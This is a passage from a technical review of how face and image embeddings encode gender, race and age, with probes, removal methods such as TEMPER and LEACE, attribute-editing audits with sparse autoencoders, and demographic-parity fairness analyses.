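| Age, linear | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Age, k-NN | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Age, MLP | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

A linear probe recovered sex from MedImageInsight's embeddings with an AUC of 0.98. This was not visible in the published plots of the embeddings because the averages for women and men differed only slightly on any one coordinate, with the difference spread over many.

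The choice of probe also mattered. The k-NN probe predicted race with an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.62, so with k-NN alone, the researchers could have concluded that none of the models encodes race. The MLP reached 0.67 to 0.80. For MedCLIP, the linear probe barely detected sex, with an AUC of 0.59, while the MLP reached 0.94. This doesn't necessarily mean that MedCLIP encodes sex nonlinearly, because a linear probe can also do badly if it is trained badly.

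Sourget and colleagues warn that recovering an attribute with a probe does not show whether the model uses it for another task. In their results, sex was the easiest attribute to recover, but the models' accuracy at detecting disease differed mainly between age groups.

### What remains after removing a direction

If gender is spread over many axes, the natural remedy is to remove a direction instead of an axis. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two earlier methods for removing gender stereotypes from word embeddings, such as the association of "nurse" with women. One removes the gender direction from every word that isn't gendered by definition. The other trains a new embedding that concentrates gender in its last coordinate, which users can drop.

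Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words most strongly associated with gender in the original embedding, half male and half female. They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. After the gender direction was removed, the classifier still predicted a word's original association with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before. For the embedding with a dedicated gender coordinate, accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.7% for an ordinary embedding of the same text.

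The information survives because removing one direction leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "teacher". The test used words with extreme associations, so typical words would be harder to classify. The labels also describe stereotypes about words, not people's gender. Still, this is a clear example of an embedding where training put gender on one axis but gender could still be predicted from the other coordinates.

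Removing a linear direction can fail in the same way for faces. Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE, which makes an attribute unpredictable for linear classifiers while changing the embeddings as little as possible. An MLP still predicted gender with 96.0% accuracy, about the same as the 95.8% before the removal. Logistic regression's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, so an auditor who used only this linear probe would have judged the removal successful.

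### SensitiveNets and later tests

In *SensitiveNets*, Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019) trained extra layers to transform existing face embeddings. The training aimed to keep photographs of the same person close together while making it harder for a classifier to identify gender or ethnicity. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the transformed embeddings, a neural network's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 58.8% for gender and from 98.8% to 55.1% for ethnicity, which had three categories. Face-matching accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.8%.

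The classifiers still beat chance, which is 50% for gender and 33% for ethnicity, so the transformed embeddings retained some of this information. In a t-SNE plot, the original embeddings formed six clusters by gender and ethnicity, while the transformed ones formed none. The classifiers' accuracy is better evidence of what remained than the plot, which the researchers read as a sign that the method could eliminate these attributes.

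Öztürk and colleagues rebuilt the method, which has no public code, and tested it with stronger probes on embeddings from another network. At every setting, at least one probe predicted gender with 92% accuracy or more. The two results are not directly comparable, because the networks and training data also differed. But the extra layers are linear. A linear transformation destroys information only if it reduces the number of dimensions; otherwise, a sufficiently good probe can undo it.

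### TEMPER and the attacker it assumes

TEMPER, the method that Öztürk and colleagues propose, replaces an embedding of 512 numbers with a shorter list, often 22 to 128, each a weighted sum of the original numbers. It starts from the leading principal components and adjusts the weights until a classifier can no longer predict the attribute. A further term in the training keeps the lists for photographs of the same person similar.

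The assumed attacker trains a classifier on transformed templates of people whose gender or ethnicity is known, then applies it to other people's templates. To represent such attackers, the researchers trained four kinds of probe on a large public collection of faces: logistic regression, k-NN, a support vector classifier and an MLP with four hidden layers. They tested the probes on different collections and used the most accurate probe's result, averaging accuracy over the groups so that each counted equally. Without any removal, this accuracy was 96.0% for gender and 90.0% for four ethnic groups.

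A method can make gender unpredictable by destroying the embedding, so the researchers also measured how well the templates still identify people. The table gives the percentage of genuine pairs that the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people. Without removal, the figure is 97.6%. Each column includes only settings where the best attacker's accuracy is at most the number shown.

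| Method | Gender ≤ 52.5% | Gender ≤ 60% | Ethnicity ≤ 27.5% | Ethnicity ≤ 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep random coordinates | 4.0 | 69.1 | 31.5 | 79.0 |
| Keep leading principal components | 5.1 | 82.3 | 37.3 | 82.2 |
| Delete the most predictive coordinates | none | 79.3 | none | 78.5 |
| TEMPER | 82.4 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 95.0 |

IVE, the method in the third row, comes closest to deleting a gender axis. It uses a random forest to find the coordinates that best predict the attribute, then deletes between 250 and 500 of the 512. Even so, it never brought the best attacker down to 52.5% for gender. For ethnicity, it did about as well as keeping random coordinates. If a few axes had held the attribute, using labels to choose them should have given IVE a large advantage.

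Most of TEMPER's effect at 22 dimensions also comes from having fewer dimensions. Keeping only the 22 leading principal components reduced the best attacker's accuracy for gender from 96.0% to 58.4%, and TEMPER's training reduced it further to 52.2%. This further reduction is small but valuable, because the simpler methods could bring the attacker's accuracy close to chance only by losing most of their ability to identify people.

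Attackers can learn more when their training photographs come from the same source as the stolen templates. Öztürk and colleagues also trained attackers on half of each test collection and tested them on different people in the other half. For gender, one TEMPER setting stayed below 52.5%, while another rose to 53.6%. For ethnicity, every setting rose above the near-chance limit of 27.5%, and one rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. The near-chance results for ethnicity therefore hold only for attackers who train on photographs from a different source.

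None of these methods protects someone if the attacker already has a labelled template of them. The attacker can match another template of that person to the labelled one and copy the label, as long as the system can still recognise people. Each TEMPER model removes only one attribute, so the results don't show how much accuracy an operator would lose by removing gender and ethnicity together.

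## Changing one attribute and watching which axes move

Probes and scores use unaltered photographs, so an auditor using them can't easily tell an axis for skin colour from one for a correlated attribute such as hair length. An intervention avoids this problem by changing one attribute and keeping the rest of the face the same.

An auditor can change one attribute in an image, embed both versions and measure how far each axis moves. The auditor can also change the value on one axis, decode the new embedding and measure how much each attribute in the picture changes. A latent traversal makes this second kind of edit, but a viewer judges the result by eye. Measuring the pictures gives the size of each unwanted change, including changes a viewer would overlook.

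### The response table

Suppose an auditor makes three separate edits to each of 100 faces and embeds the results. This table gives invented numbers for the average movement along three axes, measured in standard deviations of each axis among real faces.

| Edit | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender presentation, masculine to feminine | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Skin tone, light to dark | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
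| Hair, short to long | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

If each axis encoded only one attribute, every number off the diagonal would be zero. In the top row, changing gender presentation moves axis 3 as well as axis 1. In the first column, axis 1 also responds to skin tone and hair length. Darkening a face's skin moves the face half a standard deviation towards the feminine end of axis 1, which is direct evidence that this axis mixes gender with skin colour.

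Some of this movement may come from edits that changed more than the intended attribute. Suppose human raters find that the gender edit also lengthened the hair, by 0.4 times as much as the hair edit did. If the effects are additive, the auditor can correct the top row by subtracting 0.4 times the bottom row. This gives 1.64, 0.10 and 0.00, so the movement on axis 3 came entirely from the longer hair. If the raters find that the skin edit changed only skin colour, its effect of 0.50 on axis 1 needs no correction.

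A coordinate can also move for every face and still have an average movement of zero. In the embedding (g, r×g), changing a face from masculine to feminine moves the second coordinate by +2 if the light comes from one side and by −2 if it comes from the other. With equal numbers of each, these movements average to zero. The auditor should therefore also report the average absolute movement.

With 512 axes, a useful summary is the share of the total squared movement that falls on the claimed axis. For the gender edit in the table, this share is 90% before the correction and over 99% after it. In the face recognition network that Parde and colleagues studied, if a gender edit moved each of the 512 units by the difference between its average values for women and men, the unit most closely related to gender would account for less than 2% of the squared movement.

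Editing needs far fewer faces than comparing groups of people, because each face serves as its own comparison. Suppose an edit moves an axis by 0.1 standard deviations on average, and this movement has a standard deviation of 0.3 across faces. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the auditor needs

n = (2.8 × 0.3/0.1)² ≈ 71 faces.

Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between separate groups of light-skinned and dark-skinned people would take about 1,570 people in each group.

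### Generating faces that differ in one attribute

Photographs of the same person with different skin tones or gender presentations are rare, so researchers generate them. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. They generated 5,000 faces and had people rate each one for gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up and smiling. For each attribute, they fitted a linear model that predicts the ratings from the generator's numbers. The model's weights give the direction in which to shift a face's numbers to change that attribute.

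These directions overlapped, so shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers corrected this by making each direction perpendicular to the original directions of the other attributes. Suppose the generator took only two numbers as input, with gender along (1, 0) and hair length along (0.6, 0.8). A step along the hair direction would also move the face by 0.6 along the gender direction. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.8), which changes hair length without changing the predicted gender. In the examples the researchers show, the correction removed the change in apparent gender. It made little difference to the skin-colour edits, whose direction was already nearly perpendicular to the others.

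They then made 1,000 grids of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. People rated these faces too. The researchers used the ratings instead of the intended attributes, which mattered because raters saw some of the intended women as men. Removing faces that looked fake or ambiguous left 5,713 of the 8,000.

Some side effects remained. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard, and changing a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings. Balakrishnan and colleagues show pictures of both but do not report their average size. To adjust for side effects, they used all the rated attributes together in a regression to predict a gender classifier's errors. The regression could account for beards but not for earrings, because people had rated only the beards.

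An auditor can use the same regression to predict a face's position on an axis instead of the classifier's error. Each coefficient estimates how far the face moves along the axis when one attribute changes and the other rated attributes stay the same. Together, the coefficients form a corrected response table.

The adjustment can remove too much. People judge gender from a photograph partly by beards and make-up, so if the regression holds them fixed, an axis that responds only to beards will seem unrelated to gender. The auditor has to decide before the test which traits count as gender presentation and which as side effects.

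The experiment also shows that changing one attribute at a time can separate effects that are mixed together in ordinary photographs. On photographs of members of parliament, two gender classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while hair length, facial hair, make-up, age and gender all affected them. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the photographs had short hair, so the apparent effect of skin colour was partly due to hair length.

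### Edits to faces in a recognition system

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, applied this approach to face recognition networks. From each of 100 starting faces, they generated six faces, a man and a woman each of White, Black and East Asian appearance. They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of these 600 faces, which gave 10,200 images. Nine people rated each image, and nine judged whether each pair of images showed the same person, which gave 555,000 ratings in total.

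The ratings confirmed that age, expression and gender changed as intended. But the researchers acknowledge that their edits can also change other attributes, especially when they edit several at once, and they do not report the average size of these unintended changes. They found their directions for race and gender using labels from an automatic classifier. Balakrishnan and colleagues had generally avoided this, because if the classifier confuses correlated attributes, the directions will mix them too.

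Liang and colleagues measured how the edits affected the similarity between two faces' embeddings in three recognition networks. Similarity fell as the head turned. Pairs made from different starting faces were also less similar when they differed in race or gender than when they matched. This is good evidence that race and gender affect the embeddings, but it does not show which axes they move, because (g, s) and (u, v) would give identical similarities. An auditor could find this out by embedding the same images and recording the change on each axis.

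### Responses to the editing itself

An axis may also move because an edit leaves traces in the image. Xu tested for this in the audit of image-quality programs by changing skin lightness in steps, up to 15 points on the L\* scale, without changing the other pixels. The audit used 54 generated faces and 210 real photographs. LAION-Aesthetics, the program whose preference reversed between the two sets, had an asymmetry of −0.211 on the generated faces and +0.032 on the photographs. A negative value means that darker versions of a face scored higher.

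On the photographs, the program mostly scored both lighter and darker versions lower than the unedited image. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the scores by a similar amount, so the drop came mainly from the editing itself. Xu attributes the result on generated faces to other differences in how the generator draws faces with different skin tones.

The reversal was not universal. Xu compared three measures for each of four programs, and only four of the 12 comparisons gave significant results with opposite signs. The audit also tested quality scores, not embeddings. It is still a good reason to repeat any response table on real photographs where possible, and to add two checks:

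- Edit in both directions. An axis that tracks skin tone should move one way when the skin gets lighter and the other way when it gets darker. If it moves the same way both times, it is probably responding to traces of the edit.
- Add a row for a placebo edit, such as the same change of lightness applied to the background. If darkening the skin moves the gender axis by 0.50 and darkening the background moves it by 0.45, the axis may respond mainly to the brightness of the picture.

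Xu proposes three conditions for a clean edit: the attribute can be changed without changing the rest of the picture, the edit is reversible and leaves few traces, and the attribute has a reliable continuous measure. Skin lightness met all three conditions and body width met none. Gender presentation seems to fail the first because it involves face shape, hair and make-up, so the gender row of a response table will usually be less reliable than the skin row.

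Even a clean edit to skin lightness covers only part of what people mean by skin colour. It does not deliberately change hue, and Xu points out that it does not reproduce a change in racial appearance, which also involves hair texture and facial features.

### Editing an axis and measuring the picture

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, measured the effect of changing each unit of an object-recognition network. The network had no decoder, so they fitted a linear map from its 2,048 units to the numbers that a separate image generator takes as input. They changed one unit at a time and compared the pictures generated before and after each change. For dogs, they measured 45 properties of each picture, such as the size and brightness of the ears, legs and eyes.

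To summarise whether a unit changed one property or many, they used a sparsity score. If x is the list of changes in k properties,

sparsity = (√k − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√k − 1).

The sparsity score is 1 if only one attribute changes and 0 if all change equally. Suppose an axis edit changes gender presentation by 0.9 standard deviations, skin tone by 0.3 and hair length by 0. The sum of the changes is 1.2, the square root of the sum of squares is 0.95, and the score is 0.64. If the auditor adds seven attributes that don't change, the score rises to 0.88, although skin tone changes as much as before. The list of attributes should therefore be short, and the auditor should report the individual changes alongside the score.

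Wehrheim and colleagues found a few units with very high sparsity, such as units for long legs or larger eyes, but most units scored lower and many had overlapping effects. Scoring every unit is a better basis for judging a network than looking at a few traversals. The method currently works only with generated images, and the results for dogs are a poor guide to how a face recognition network represents gender.

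### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions to edit

If an attribute is spread over hundreds of axes, editing them one at a time will show little. A sparse autoencoder looks for more useful directions by rewriting the embedding as a much longer list of mostly zero values, called features. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe a common version. It turns an embedding x into features f and then into a reconstruction x̂:

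f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)  
x̂ = Df + b

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the lists of numbers b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σfᵢ.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

Each column of D is a direction in the original embedding. The autoencoder rebuilds a face by summing the directions of its few active features, each multiplied by the feature's value. For example, it might rebuild a face as 0.5 times a "beard" direction plus 0.3 times a "glasses" direction. Finding a feature for gender would therefore show that the embedding has a gender direction, but not that it has a gender axis.

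To test what a feature does, Stevens and colleagues change its value, rebuild the embedding and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct in the original. They compare the model's output before and after the change. When they suppressed a feature for sand, the model relabelled the sandy parts of a photograph as earth or water and left the other labels almost unchanged. They conclude that such features work independently in practice, but their evidence is a set of example pictures, which doesn't show how often other labels change.

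### SCOUT, step by step

Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, applied sparse autoencoders to the templates of four face recognition networks. They trained each autoencoder on about 17 million templates to rewrite 512 numbers as 8,192 features, with an average of 32 active per face. To find and test a feature for an attribute such as baldness, they took the following steps:

1. **Selectivity.** CLIP scored the training photographs against phrases such as "bald person" and "thick hair". The researchers took the 1,024 photographs with the highest scores and the 1,024 with the lowest. A feature's selectivity is the share of the first group in which it is active minus the share of the second. If it is active for 70% of the bald faces and 5% of the others, its selectivity is 0.65.
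2. **Agreement with top images.** For each of the ten most selective features, they collected the 10,000 faces with the highest values, using one photograph per person. They kept the feature only if CLIP classified at least 80% of these faces as bald.
3. **Intervention.** They added the feature's direction d, scaled to length 1, to a template x and rescaled the result to length 1: x′ = (x + αd)/‖x + αd‖. The number α sets the strength of the edit.
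4. **Attribute gain.** A decoder drew a face from each template, and CLIP scored the faces using a new set of phrases. The gain is the score after the edit minus the score before it.

The agreement step is stricter than looking at the top nine or 16 images, because it uses thousands of faces and a fixed threshold. But it doesn't show that a feature carries only one attribute. A feature for "bald man" would pass the first two steps as a baldness feature, since nearly all its top images could show bald men.

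The intervention worked for baldness in all four networks, with average gains of 0.28 to 0.53 at α = 0.4. The researchers also compared SCOUT with two methods that edit the image and then embed it again. The table gives the largest average gain that each method reached in enough of the tests, followed by the cosine similarity between the templates before and after the edit.

| Attribute | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
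|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

East Asian appearance is the only sensitive attribute in this comparison, and it is the one for which SCOUT had its smallest gain and changed the template most. This would make sense if recognition networks use features linked to ancestry to tell people apart, as Liang and colleagues' results suggest. The result does not show that the networks have a direction for skin colour, because CLIP may also respond to eye shape or hair.

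SCOUT also doesn't measure whether other attributes change. The gain covers only the requested attribute, and similarity shows how far the template moved, whatever the reason. The researchers also checked whether the networks still recognised people after a strong edit with α = 1. At a threshold that accepts one in 100 pairs of different people, the most disruptive feature raised the share of same-person pairs rejected by at most 0.5 percentage points. This is useful evidence that the edits preserve identity, but a direction could make every face more masculine and still pass this recognition check.

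The missing measurements would be easy to add because the researchers already had decoded faces from before and after each edit. They could score them for gender presentation, skin tone, age and hair. If the "bald" direction had a gain of 0.50 for baldness and 0.30 for masculine appearance, the 0.30 would show how entangled masculine appearance is with that direction. Edits of the same length along random directions would show how much these scores change under any edit.

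CLIP alone would be a weak test, because Zhao and colleagues found that gender and race overlap in its embeddings. The new phrases in the last step help detect results that depend on particular wording, but not errors caused by CLIP confusing attributes. Human raters, or classifiers tested on a balanced set of faces, would provide an independent check.

### Comparison with FaceMINT

SCOUT builds on *FaceMINT* (Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, 2025), a software library for studying face recognition networks with sparse autoencoders. FaceMINT can also change individual features, but Todorov and colleagues note that it relies largely on people to interpret them, for example by looking at the images that give a feature its highest values. *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar approach. Relying on people to interpret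 features has the same weaknesses as an axis plot and is also slow. At one minute per feature, inspecting the 65,536 features of a FaceMINT autoencoder would take over 1,000 hours.

FaceMINT's larger autoencoders reconstruct templates almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the originals. SCOUT's similarities are between 0.77 and 0.83, so 31% to 41% of a template's squared length lies outside the direction of its reconstruction. Todorov and colleagues accept this because they want a compact list of directions for editing. This is a serious gap for an audit, because the part the features leave out could contain information about gender. Even if no SCOUT feature changed gender, the auditor would still need to test the whole template with probes.

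### Separating the embedding from the decoder

When an axis edit changes two attributes in a picture, the cause may be the decoder. Suppose an edit changes only the part of an embedding that represents baldness. A decoder trained on photographs in which most bald people are men may still draw a more masculine face. The response table would then show entanglement that is not in the embedding. The table can also miss entanglement that is in the embedding, because a decoder that ignores part of an embedding will not draw changes to that part.

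Todorov and colleagues partly address this by decoding the same edited templates with two independently trained decoders. For four further attributes, the gains were in the same direction with both decoders but differed in size. This agreement makes it less likely that the intended change comes from a quirk of one decoder. It is weaker evidence about unwanted changes, because both decoders could have learned the same correlations from photographs.

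An auditor can also measure unwanted changes without decoding. If a linear probe predicts gender from a template using weights w, adding αd changes its score by α(w·d) before rescaling. A large change shows that the edit moves the template in a direction that predicts gender. The auditor should train the probe on faces in which gender and the edited attribute are uncorrelated. Otherwise, the probe may use baldness, for example, to predict gender, and an edit that changes only baldness will appear to change gender too.

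A β-VAE lets an auditor edit either an image or an axis. With a face recognition network or the network in *A View From Somewhere*, the auditor can still edit images directly, but editing an axis requires a separately trained decoder.

Context Embedding Networks allow neither, because they only store positions for a fixed set of faces. To test edited faces, researchers would have to collect new judgements and refit the model, so the results would show how the edit changed people's judgements and the positions fitted to them.

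## What separation does for the fairness of predictions

Probes and interventions show what an embedding contains. Anyone who uses the embedding to make decisions also needs to know whether a classifier trained on it will treat women and men alike. Separated axes can help the classifier do so, but much less if the outcome it predicts is more common in one group.

### Demographic parity

Let ŷ be a classifier's prediction and s the sensitive attribute. The predictions satisfy demographic parity if

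p(ŷ = y | s = s₁) = p(ŷ = y | s = s₂)

for every possible prediction y and every pair of groups s₁ and s₂. When the prediction is yes or no and there are two groups, the parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of "yes". If a program shortlists 30% of women and 45% of men, the gap is 15 percentage points. Whether the predictions are correct does not enter into it, so a program that shortlists people at random has no gap.

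### The best possible classifier can break parity

If smiling is equally common among light-skinned and dark-skinned people, a good smile detector might be expected to satisfy parity automatically. Locatello and colleagues prove that it may not. Their counterexample is abstract, but dim photographs can illustrate it. Suppose that half of all people are smiling and half have light skin, independently of each other, and that the light is so poor that a smile shows only on a light-skinned face. The photograph then has only two states:

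- A smile is visible in a quarter of the photographs, and all of these people are smiling.
- No smile is visible in the other three quarters. These are the dark-skinned people who are smiling, the dark-skinned people who are not, and the light-skinned people who are not, in equal numbers. A third of them are therefore smiling.

A classifier that reproduces these probabilities answers "smiling" for every visible smile and for a third of the remaining photographs. The rate of "smiling" is 1/3 for dark-skinned people. For light-skinned people it is

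½ × 1 + ½ × 1/3 = 2/3,

so the parity gap is 33 points. The theorem calls this classifier "perfect", in the sense that p(ŷ | photograph) = p(y | photograph), but it is wrong a third of the time. A classifier that always gives the likelier answer is wrong only a quarter of the time, but its gap is 50 points because it never answers "smiling" for a dark-skinned person.

No embedding can solve this problem, because the photographs don't show the missing smiles. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that some cases of this kind may not allow good and fair predictions, whatever the representation. If the photographs showed clearly whether each person was smiling, the best possible classifier would always be right, and its predictions would satisfy parity because the groups smile at equal rates. A real classifier might still fail to separate smiling from skin colour, since its training doesn't specifically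 reward it for doing so. An embedding that already puts the two on separate axes could help with this.

### Disentanglement and unfairness in 12,600 models

To test this idea, Locatello and colleagues reused 12,600 VAEs from the earlier experiment on learning without labels, which covered seven image collections of shapes and objects. For each model, they took every pair of attributes in turn, treating one as the target and the other as sensitive. They trained a classifier (gradient-boosted trees) on 10,000 labelled examples to predict the target from the embedding, for a total of more than 90,000 classifiers. The classifiers never had access to the sensitive attribute, and the two attributes were always independent.

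The researchers measured unfairness with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

unfairness = average over s of ½ Σ_y |p(ŷ = y) − p(ŷ = y | s)|.

In the smile example, the overall rate of "smiling" is 1/2 and the two groups' rates are 1/3 and 2/3, so the unfairness score is 1/6, or about 17%. With a yes-or-no prediction and two groups of equal size, the score is always half the parity gap.

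Each model's score was its average over all the prediction tasks. On five of the seven collections, the worst models scored 15% to 25%, while other models of the same images scored much lower. The choice of embedding therefore mattered, even though none of the training methods aimed at fairness.

More disentangled models tended to be fairer. DCI disentanglement correlated most strongly with lower unfairness, followed by MIG, the β-VAE score, the FactorVAE score and SAP. Modularity did not correlate with it consistently, perhaps because small amounts of mixing barely change the modularity score, although Locatello and colleagues do not test that explanation.

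Disentanglement might be linked to fairness only through accuracy, because classifiers are more accurate on disentangled embeddings and more accurate classifiers were also fairer. The researchers therefore compared each model with the five models closest to it in accuracy, subtracting those models' average scores from its own. For example, a model might have a DCI disentanglement of 0.60 and an unfairness of 0.08, while its five neighbours average 0.45 and 0.10. Its adjusted scores are then +0.15 and −0.02, so it is more disentangled and fairer than models of similar accuracy.

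After adjusting for accuracy, the link between disentanglement and fairness was weaker but usually still there. Apart from modularity, the exceptions were the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D, and DCI disentanglement, MIG and SAP on SmallNORB. The best overall predictor of fairness therefore failed on one of the seven datasets.

The connection with accuracy can help in choosing a fairer classifier when nobody has recorded the sensitive attribute. Locatello and colleagues repeatedly picked the most accurate of many classifiers, each trained on a different embedding of the same images, and compared it with one picked at random. The most accurate classifier was the fairer of the two 84.2% of the time. They warn that this is not guaranteed, because embeddings differ in more than their disentanglement. The method also requires many embeddings of varying quality, which an operator with a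 single face recognition network does not have.

They also caution that the correlations depend on which models they included and might differ with other methods or settings. The evidence is also observational, because nobody took an embedding and changed only its disentanglement. For an audit of faces, the main limitation is the assumption that the target and the sensitive attribute are independent. Unfairness rose when Träuble and colleagues correlated the two.

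### When the target is correlated with gender

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of women and men, and 60% of the women and 40% of the men are smiling. Suppose also that the embedding is perfectly separated, with one axis for gender and one for smiling. A classifier that uses only the smiling axis and never makes a mistake will label 60% of the women and 40% of the men as smiling, so it has a parity gap of 20 percentage points.

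Adjusting the classifier does not help as long as it uses only that axis. Let it answer "smiling" with probability a for people who are smiling and b for people who are not. The rates are 0.6a + 0.4b for women and 0.4a + 0.6b for men, which gives

parity gap = 0.2 × |a − b|.

The gap disappears only if a = b, and then the classifier ignores whether anyone is smiling.

A classifier that also uses the gender axis can do much better. It could answer "smiling" for half of each group by wrongly labelling one woman in ten as not smiling and one man in ten as smiling. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true rates. That difference is 20 points here, so this classifier has the smallest possible total. Ignoring the smiling axis gives error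 rates that add up to 100 points. Deleting a clean gender axis can therefore make parity harder to achieve, because the classifier needs gender to determine which errors to make in each group.

Whether those errors are desirable depends on the target. If smiling really is more common among the women in the photographs, there is no obvious reason to remove that difference from a smile detector's predictions. Another fairness criterion, equalized odds, requires people with the same true label to have the same chance of each prediction, whatever their group. The error-free classifier meets this criterion, but the one adjusted for parity fails it because it recognises every smiling man and only five of every six smiling women.

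Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested this conflict on five tabular data sets and two chest X-ray tasks, after removing half the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them. They trained embeddings to have the same distribution in both groups, which would guarantee parity if the distributions matched exactly. On the Dutch data set, the parity gap fell from 0.30 to 0.01, but the gap in equalized odds rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and the AUC for the target fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The gap in equalized odds rose in four of the seven tests and fell in the other three, including both X-ray tasks. The method did not completely remove the group information in any of the tests.

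Matching the groups only among people with the same true label left an equalized-odds gap of 0.03, a parity gap of 0.27 and an AUC of 0.89 on the Dutch data. This kind of matching also still works when the target becomes more or less common in a group. By contrast, when embeddings were matched across whole groups with equal true rates, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19 after the rates moved apart.

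### Building separation in

Instead of hoping that training will separate the attributes, a designer can use labels to require it and then drop the sensitive part. The encoder that Creager and colleagues audited with probes works this way. It is a variant of the VAE, with one coordinate b_j for each sensitive attribute a_j and a block z for everything else. They set three conditions:

- z is independent of every b_j.
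- The sensitive coordinates are independent of one another.
- Each b_j carries a lot of information about its own attribute a_j.

The coordinates inside z may be correlated, since nobody needs to edit them separately. If b_j determines gender and z is independent of b_j, then z contains nothing about gender, and any classifier that uses only z satisfies parity. The condition that b_j determines gender is essential, because if b_j were pure noise, z would be independent of it and could still contain everything about gender.

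The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and accurate prediction of the sensitive labels. As in Funke and colleagues' method, a second network compares real embeddings with shuffled ones and adds a penalty. The labels are needed only during training. Afterwards, an operator can drop the gender coordinate for one task, the age coordinate for another, or both.

Creager and colleagues first tested the method on simple shapes whose type was correlated with their horizontal position. The classifier had to predict position without favouring either type. Dropping the shape coordinate removed almost all of the parity gap with little loss of accuracy. For comparison, they deleted the coordinate most correlated with shape in β-VAE and in other models trained without one or the other condition. None of these deletions reduced the gap by more than about 0.05.

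The results were weaker on real data. On a table of 1,994 neighbourhoods, the method was generally more accurate than its rivals at a given parity gap, but not for every combination of sensitive attributes. On CelebA, the classifiers predicted "Heavy Makeup", and the sensitive attributes were "Male", "Chubby" and "Eyeglasses". This is a hard test because heavy make-up is far more common among the women. Neither the new method nor β-VAE was consistently better, and for some groups the new method found no solution with a small gap. Some of the fairness came from noise, because the researchers fed the classifiers randomly sampled embeddings. Using each face's average embedding instead raised accuracy but made the parity gap much worse.

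In *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020) also divide the embedding. They train one part for the target and one for the sensitive attribute, and push the average positions of the two parts towards being perpendicular. Perpendicular averages do not make the parts independent, so they also train the target part so that a classifier's predictions of the sensitive attribute from it are as uncertain as possible.

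*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) learns during training which axes to drop. An axis stays in the "fair" part if its values vary less among people with the same target label than among people of the same gender. Further loss terms push gender information out of the fair part and into the rest, and the classifier receives only the fair part. The paper tests this on CelebA's "Attractive" tag, which annotators gave to women 40 percentage points more often than to men. An ordinary classifier exaggerated the difference, with a parity gap of 52.8 points. FairSplit reduced the gap to 18.3 but lowered average precision, a measure of accuracy, from 84.5 to 80.4. The case for overriding the difference is stronger here than with smiling, because the "Attractive" tag records annotators' opinions.

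Giving gender information its own part of the embedding reduced the gap, which was 26.6 points when the researchers penalised gender information in the whole embedding without splitting it. However, a nonlinear probe could still recover the sensitive attribute from the fair part. The method also depends on accurate labels, and its advantage disappeared when 30% of the gender labels were wrong.

### Selecting and projecting sparse features

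Retraining is not always possible, so some methods edit the finished embedding. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, use a sparse autoencoder to find a gender direction in CLIP and then remove it. The usual approach sets the gender features to zero. Theirs, called S&P TopK, works as follows:

1. Run labelled photographs of women and men through the autoencoder, and select the 16 features whose values differ most between the two groups.
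2. Train a logistic regression to predict gender from those 16 values.
3. Each feature has a list of encoder weights, which the autoencoder uses to detect it. Add up the 16 lists, each multiplied by its weight in the logistic regression, to get one direction v.
4. Remove that direction from every embedding x: x′ = x − (v·x / v·v) v.

The weighted sum matters because the features do not represent gender alone. Bărbălau and colleagues describe them as "human + male" and "human + female". In a simplified embedding with one coordinate for human traits such as hair and one for gender, these would be the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and removing both would delete both coordinates. The logistic regression gives the two features weights with opposite signs, and their difference is (0, 2), which represents only gender.

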